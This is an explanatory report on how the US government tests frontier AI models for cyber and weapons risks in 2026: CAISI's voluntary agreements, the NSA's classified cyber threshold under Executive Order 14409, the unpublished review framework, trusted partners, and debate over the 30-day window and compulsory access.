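# How the United States government assesses threats from frontier AI models

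## The agencies involved and how the present system came about

The United States government tests the most capable AI models to judge whether they could help someone attack computer networks or build weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, leads the unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, has a central role in a classified process that measures the models' cyber abilities. Other departments lend experts, pass warnings to banks and hospitals, or decide how to respond to the results.

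Almost all of this system rests on presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies, so a president can rearrange it by signing an order. Donald Trump did so more than once between June and October 2026. CAISI opened as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025, and has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. This report uses "CAISI" for later events too, because that was the agency's name during most of the events covered.

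### What the tests measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. There is no fixed threshold, so a model leaves the category as better ones arrive. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can change the model or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and nobody can take them back. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, also assesses open-weight models. One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to the office's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence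 (CAISSI)*.

An evaluation is a structured test of how well a model performs on particular tasks. The testers set the tasks, record what the model does and score the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described as "essentially a standardized test for AI". A pre-deployment evaluation is one done before the developer releases the model.

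A model's test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its abilities through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Safeguards, which are the training, filters and account controls that stop a model from giving dangerous help, have a similar effect because a model may refuse a question it could answer. Testers who want to measure the model's underlying abilities therefore prefer a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

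Whether a model's capability amounts to a threat is a judgement that depends on who could get hold of the model, what they want, what they could already do without it, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that about 50 organisations were using the same model to find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software. Both uses require the same skill, so a test score alone cannot show whether a model will be used for attack or defence.

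The measure that comes closest to bridging the gap is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. The amount of uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. FedScoop described uplift as help beyond a person's existing knowledge, a low bar that almost any reference book clears. The same answer may add very little to what a person could get from a search engine, a textbook and last year's models.

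Developers also run their own tests, and three of their terms recur in government documents and press reports. A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which extra precautions or review are meant to begin. A company safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

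### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* equates this threshold to a model of roughly a trillion parameters, but the conversion is loose because computation also depends on the amount of training data.

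Computation is useful as a trigger because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is a crude guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do, and improvements in training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation. The 2026 approach, which attaches consequences to measured cyber ability, avoids this problem but requires a good test and a finished or nearly finished model to run it on.

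The Biden administration also set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

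In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. On November 20 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it described as a way to carry out the memorandum. The taskforce was meant to bring in knowledge that a standards institute does not have. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department and the National Institutes of Health. They were to cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members would develop test methods together and hold joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers act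 as attackers.

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, which ended the reporting duty. Neither of the AI directives he signed in June 2026 restored that duty. The voluntary half of the Biden system lasted longer. The institute and its taskforce kept running, and Memorandum 25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after the executive order was rescinded.

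The institute's purpose changed first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Trump had instructed the three advisers who drafted it to sustain American dominance in AI by clearing away Biden's rules, but the plan kept testing and gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks. The mission now on CAISI's official page reflects both aims. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

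In practice the promotional side could look larger than the testing side. Slides NIST (2026) presented in March list five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for danger fits under secure deployment but is not a separate focus area. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into a system, to AI security, meaning protection against attack.

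### The orders of 2026

Mythos changed the administration's position in the spring. Anthropic wanted to extend the preview to another 70 organisations, but the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well. In May NIST announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to supply models for testing, on terms similar to those that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted in 2024. The TRAINS taskforce was already eighteen months old and had grown to more than ten agencies, although *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* presents it as new and created for the occasion. The article also reports that officials were considering an order that would require government approval before any model could go on the market.

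The order that Trump signed on June 2 took the opposite approach. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the foundation of the present system. It gave two tasks, due in 60 days (by August 1), to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and the Homeland Security Department acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

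They were to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official for cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. They were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a company can find out whether a model it is building would qualify, give the government early access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a covered model before the public does. Under a separate clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

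The rest of the order is mainly about defence. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. CISA also had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

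The Congressional Research Service found that a review window before release gives agencies a chance to spot a dangerous ability earlier than they otherwise would. It also found that the scheme fails if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or if the window is too short for the tests. Gathering sensitive details about models in federal computer systems also creates a target for attackers. The order came without new money, and the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its budget for the 2027 fiscal year. Under the text of the order, the threshold covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model on that ground.

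Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's Memorandum 25. It mainly covers the government's own use of AI, and requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. In May the Defense Department had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

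NSPM-11 does call for testing, but mainly to check that AI systems used by soldiers and analysts are reliable and secure. It gave the Defense Department, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national-security work. These methods don't address whether an outsider could use the same system to attack a power grid, although both kinds of testing draw on some of the same laboratories and people. A roadmap for computing resources, due in early September, was to include an "AI test range" for national-security uses if Congress provided the money.

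The memorandum makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection and analysis under the Director of National Intelligence. It also brings together the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help "willing" companies protect their models from theft. It singles out malicious distillation, a form of theft in which an outsider trains a rival model on the original model's answers. The help may include intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and joint red-team exercises. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the published text does not show the full division of labour.

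NSPM-11 also contains the strongest means of pressuring companies in either June document. Agency heads must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends. That clause seems to respond to a dispute in March, when Anthropic tried to limit military use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons and the White House barred the model from military use, though the memorandum names no company. Exceptions of up to a year can cover test and evaluation arrangements, so the government could keep testing a company's models after it stops buying from that company.

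Some of the autumn changes were to vocabulary. On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026), the Navy applies the new term to exactly the systems that fall under the existing legal definition of AI. The term does not mean machines that surpass human beings. CAISI's third name follows the same usage. The Pentagon's AI office, a founding member of TRAINS, also adopted the term when it became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

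On the same day, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The firm sees it as a move back towards self-regulation after the closer scrutiny of the June order.

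Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It is a coordinating group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group had formally adopted a charter by October 15, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, relying on press accounts of that charter, lists the vice chairs as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation.

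The Force sits above the testing agencies and has no announced testing role. At its first meeting, the members agreed to work on cyber and biological risks and on "model control and accountability", and to develop ways for companies to report incidents. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Democrats in Congress objected to the absence of new laws or rules. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing. The system's short history gives her criticism some support, since the next president has been able to revise every part that rests only on a president's directive.

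The Justice Department has since formed a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and to serve as the department's contact point for Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

### Who does what

The table shows the arrangement as of mid-November 2026. "Must companies cooperate?" refers to AI developers.

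| Body | Task | Legal basis | Must companies cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce, within NIST) | Leads unclassified evaluations of US and foreign models; main contact for industry | Commerce Secretary's decision of June 2025; no statute codifies the role, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* | No; voluntary agreements |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Pools experts from more than ten agencies for joint tests and risk assessments | Commerce announcement of November 2024, under a memorandum that Trump has since replaced | No |
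| NSA (Defense) | Helps build the classified cyber benchmark; its director designates covered frontier models; helps companies secure their models | Executive Order 14409, sec. 3; NSPM-11, secs. 4(c) and 5(f) | No |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Shares in designing the benchmark and the voluntary framework; directs the defence of civilian federal networks | Executive Order 14409, secs. 2(c) and 3 | No; its directives bind federal agencies |
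| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities; shares in designing the framework | Executive Order 14409, secs. 2(d) and 3 | No |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on the designation of covered models and on the clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409, secs. 2(d) and 3 | No |
| Energy Department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal | National laboratories contribute to TRAINS tests; the department helps companies secure their models | TRAINS membership; NSPM-11, secs. 4(c) and 4(d) | No |
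| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI; shares in writing test methods for national-security systems | NSPM-11, secs. 4(e) and 5(f) | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Runs export controls, which Commerce placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 | Export-control law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes |

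Only the export-control bureau can compel a developer, and it is not a testing body. The other agencies depend on the developer's consent. A company that sells to the government is not entirely free to refuse, given the contract clause in NSPM-11, but the clause does not clearly cover refusing a CAISI test.

CAISI has a weaker role in this arrangement than its title as industry's main contact suggests. Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. Section 3 includes Commerce only as a department to consult, through the director of NIST, while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA do the drafting. Transformer, an AI-policy publication, argued in July 2026 that the administration had sidelined the centre. It reported that CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers,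 cabinet members and business leaders. The same article cites reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, so its standing may have varied by issue.

It is unclear to whom CAISI's staff now report. On October 12 The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to the summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries a November account from the Associated Press, which cited two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally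 to a White House office. The officials cited in both reports are anonymous, and NIST's page still describes CAISI as part of the institute.

Critics told the Associated Press that the new reporting line could let politics affect the centre's findings. The centre's lack of a permanent director and the halt to its public reports on models add to that worry. Others expect closeness to the president to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That expectation has some merit, because nobody is required to act on the centre's findings and it benefits from being near the officials who read them. However, this closeness does not make the findings more independent.

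### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8, 2026. In July, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it added to the regular appropriation a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times as much. Together, the two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

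The only staffing figure available is a ratio. In July 2026, Transformer put the UK institute's headcount at more than three times CAISI's. Combined with the funding figures, this means the UK institute also has more money per employee, which matters because the work needs a lot of computing time and both bodies compete with AI companies for specialists.

CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. However, the article also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers choose what to publish in system cards, and CAISI may have passed on findings that they left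 out.

Congress has considered increasing CAISI's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June 2026, would write the centre's present functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule allowed. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. An earlier draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, somewhat more than the British institute appears to receive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Neither proposal, as Transformer describes it, would require developers to give CAISI their models for testing.

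## How the government gets access to a model before release

No federal law requires a developer to hand over a model for testing, so the government relies on two voluntary arrangements. Under agreements with CAISI, five companies supply models to be tested before and after release for several kinds of risk. Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask whether its model crosses the NSA's cyber threshold and, if it does, can give the government up to 30 days with the model before outside partners receive it. The CAISI agreements are older and better documented. The executive order carries more political weight, but the White House has not published the framework containing its working rules.

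### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, though NIST did not list the changes.

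The process starts when a developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Tests on this version approximate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or bypassing its filters, while tests on the protected version show how much dangerous help an ordinary customer could get. NIST gave no figure for how often CAISI receives a version without safeguards.

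The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Some test questions are secret, and an official who knows how a weapon works cannot type the details into a commercial service. NIST did not say how often CAISI tests this way, or whether the developer sends the model's parameters to government computers or gives testers access to the model on the developer's computers.

Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also provide for sharing information with the developer, which may then choose to change its product. NIST's announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

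By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total may include post-release assessments and other research as well as pre-release tests, because NIST gave it directly after a sentence about all three. NIST did not name the models, give results, or explain whether two rounds of tests on one model count once or twice. The total is good evidence that CAISI tests models routinely, but it is little help in judging how thorough the tests are.

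Whether every major American frontier developer now takes part depends on which companies count as frontier developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that they all do. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also counts Meta and Nvidia among the companies developing frontier models, and neither was among the five with agreements. The agreements have proved durable, since Anthropic kept its own while fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

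### The three steps in the executive order

Under the other arrangement, set out in section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners that will use the model early. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool.

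According to the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports don't mention the partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access "for up to 30 days before release", and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase. A reader would naturally take this to mean public release.

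Suppose a company gives the government a model on March 1 and uses the full 30-day window. Partners could receive the model on March 31, and the public would receive it only after the partner phase. The order sets no time limit on that phase, so the company could wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model widely. The order also has no separate timetable for a developer that wants to skip the partners and release a model directly to the public.

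Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" at any stage from a new model's development to its distribution. But the clause applies only to section 3. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

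### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. But people quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the same companies had not seen details before officials briefed them on August 4. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies at the briefing, which also included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

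Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The secrecy of the NSA's test therefore does not explain why the procedure around it is private. The order neither requires nor forbids publication.

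In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but argued that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No release had become public by early December.

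Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several unnamed people briefed on the August meetings. The table compares their account with the text of the order.

| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that pass the NSA's classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks; no clear definition of either phrase |
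| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Stage of development | "Under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several bodies, with no single agency in charge |
| Security | General requirements, including protection against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
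| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Unclear who qualifies, including whether foreign governments do |

The reported definition may be broader than the order's threshold, which concerns only cyber ability. "National-security risks" could also include help with biological or chemical weapons. Only the framework's text would show whether the sources summarised it loosely or the White House widened it beyond the order that created it.

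The limit on employees' access is also ambiguous. Nolan tentatively suggests that it would stop a company's own staff from using a model while the government reviews it. That would be a large step because companies often use unreleased models internally, and outsiders rarely see how. A narrower reading is that the limit applies only to the copy under review. This reading fits the order better because the order calls for protection against insiders and has no rule on how a company uses its own model.

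There are some practical reasons to leave out open-weight models. A voluntary scheme was never likely to reach Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, as Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). And once a developer has published a model's parameters, the government can no longer restrict access to it. But the second reason is also the best argument for testing open-weight models early, since only a warning before release could change who gets the model. CAISI can still test them afterwards, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then its findings can only help defenders and buyers.

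Nolan reports that American companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model. Some people expect the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up, because they will face fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

### Which models have gone through it

In June, before the framework existed, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26, but called the limited preview a "short-term step" and asked for "a repeatable process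 for future model releases", according to The National (2026). The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8, about twelve days later.

The clearest case since August is OpenAI's Astra. In early September, shortly before the model's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's voluntary review of it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

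Google's Gemini 4 Argon is probably a second case. When Google announced the model on September 30, it said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* says Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for pre-release access. Google's first outside users were vetted cybersecurity experts. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google was still working to give the government access while a small group of testers had the model. If so, the order differed from the one in section 3(b), where the government gets access first.

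None of these accounts says whether the NSA director decided that Astra or Argon was a covered frontier model, how many days the government had, or what the testers found. Companies may also have submitted other models without announcing it. The public evidence supports the claim that the government reviewed at least one model under the new process, but it doesn't show how well the review worked.

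### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access gives a trusted partner a valuable head start. With a new model weeks before its competitors, a bank can find and repair software flaws that those competitors do not yet know about, and a security company can build products around the model before its rivals see it. The order describes early access as a way to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but sets no conditions that a partner must meet.

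Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that without criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. She proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. Publishing them would not require the government to disclose what a particular model can do. It could announce, for example, that operators of regional power grids qualify if they meet certain security standards.

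The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism. In its hypothetical example, the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. A party committee would be hard to fit into a programme for critical infrastructure, but outsiders could not detect a less obvious case without a published list of partners or published criteria for choosing them.

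It is unclear whether OpenAI or the government chose which partners got access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* that the government was granting access case by case. OpenAI kept control over its customers if it only informed the government, but not if it needed approval for each one.

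### What a developer gains, and what refusal might cost

Some of the benefits are technical. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI has technical, scientific and national-security expertise that complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Government specialists may know about attack methods or weapons that a company cannot legally study. A review can also find a dangerous ability before the developer has to deal with it in public.

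The political benefits may matter more. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". After the June export controls, an agreed procedure also gave developers some protection against a sudden order to withdraw a model. OpenAI's request for a repeatable process suggests that the company valued predictability, even if it meant some delay.

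The order sets no formal penalty for refusing access, and section 3(c) rules out using it to create a licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have used the order to make preclearance compulsory without existing statutory authority or a new law, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Critics from different political camps say the scheme is compulsory in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the same of the order itself and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6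 as proof.

Their best evidence comes from June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch. Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reported that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. If that is accurate, OpenAI had little choice. But this happened before the framework existed, so it shows what the administration was willing to do without one. No refusal under the finished framework is publicly known, so it is unclear whether the government would now accept one.

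*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August discussions. A company that has not seen the terms may stay away because it cannot judge them. The immediate harm is probably modest, since few small companies have a closed model at the frontier. The harm would grow if customers began to treat a government review as a mark of quality, or if a small company reached the frontier and had to learn the rules weeks before its launch.

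### Whether 30 days are enough

The 30-day period may have been a political compromise. Tech Jacks Solutions says an earlier draft of the order had a mandatory 90-day review and that developers asked for 14 days, but this account is unconfirmed.

A month is plausibly enough time to run tests that already exist. An agency with a prepared set of cyber tasks can give them to a new model and compare its scores with those of earlier models. A month is much less likely to be enough for an open-ended investigation, in which testers notice an unexpected ability, find better ways to elicit it and design new tests to find out how far it goes.

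AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take longer to test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains that an agent may complete a task, such as booking a flight, but make a serious mistake along the way. Testers therefore have to examine each step the agent took, not just the result, and there is still no standard process for doing so.

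Staffing is another limit. CAISI had a small budget and unstable leadership during 2026. In April, the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's head has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The NSA has far greater resources, but the number of people it assigns to these reviews is not public. Coordinating the process among several bodies also takes time.

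Testing nearly finished models, as the government requests, gives more accurate results than testing early versions, which may be less capable than the released model. But it also leaves the developer less time to act on the results, and often too little to retrain the model. In the last month before a launch, the developer can realistically only strengthen filters, release the model to fewer customers or delay the launch.

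CAISI's agreements could relieve some of this pressure because they allow testing after release and NIST announced no 30-day limit on them. Testers could begin with an early version, use the 30 days to check the nearly final one, and continue after launch. It is unknown whether the agencies coordinate the two arrangements this way.

The government could also organize testing around the developer rather than the individual model, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended in *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). A system's abilities depend on its model, its computing power, and its scaffolding, which is the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can improve the scaffolding after the 30 days, and the same model may then do things the testers never saw. Through a continuing relationship with the developer, the government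 would catch more of these changes, but it would also see more of the company's business.

### Whether access should be compulsory

A voluntary system works worst for the developers that most need testing, because a company that suspects its model is dangerous, or is racing a competitor to release, has the strongest reason to stay out. Compulsory access would close that gap among American developers. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the government already has part of what a workable mandatory system would need, a benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

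The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can get what it needs from CAISI's existing voluntary tests. It fears that officials with coercive power would hold back models until developers made political concessions, such as changing answers that conflict with federal policy. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include major AI developers, also welcomed the voluntary approach. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, said in a press release quoted by TechTarget that the approach would prioritise strengthening critical infrastructure and fixing vulnerabilities.

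These objections apply mainly to a power to block a release. Congress could require developers to give testers access and still leave the release decision to the company. Officials would then learn about dangerous abilities without gaining a veto they could trade for favours. Such a law would not satisfy people who think the government must be able to stop a dangerous launch. Developers would also still bear the risk that a tester leaks or mishandles an unprotected model.

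The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary authority to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would be more intrusive than the text of the June order, but a company could appeal the government's decision. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier models, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its work. Either design would need many more testers than CAISI has, because requiring companies to submit every frontier model would otherwise create a backlog.

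## How capability jumps are tracked across models

A developer's new model nearly always outperforms its old one, so a higher score alone gives an agency little reason to act. The agency needs to know whether the model has improved faster than earlier models did. Testers give the new model the same tasks as older models, combine the results into one scale, and compare the new model's position on that scale with the trend. CAISI keeps its results for unreleased American models private, but it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, and these show most of the method.

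### The same tasks under the same conditions

Two models' scores are comparable only if testers gave both the same opportunity to perform well. An agent with a large budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, usually solves more tasks than it does with a small one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) capped each attempt at 500,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and at 1 million on two other tests. Tokens the model wrote counted far more towards the cap than tokens it read. The testers also ran the Chinese models on their own cloud servers, and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up correctly.

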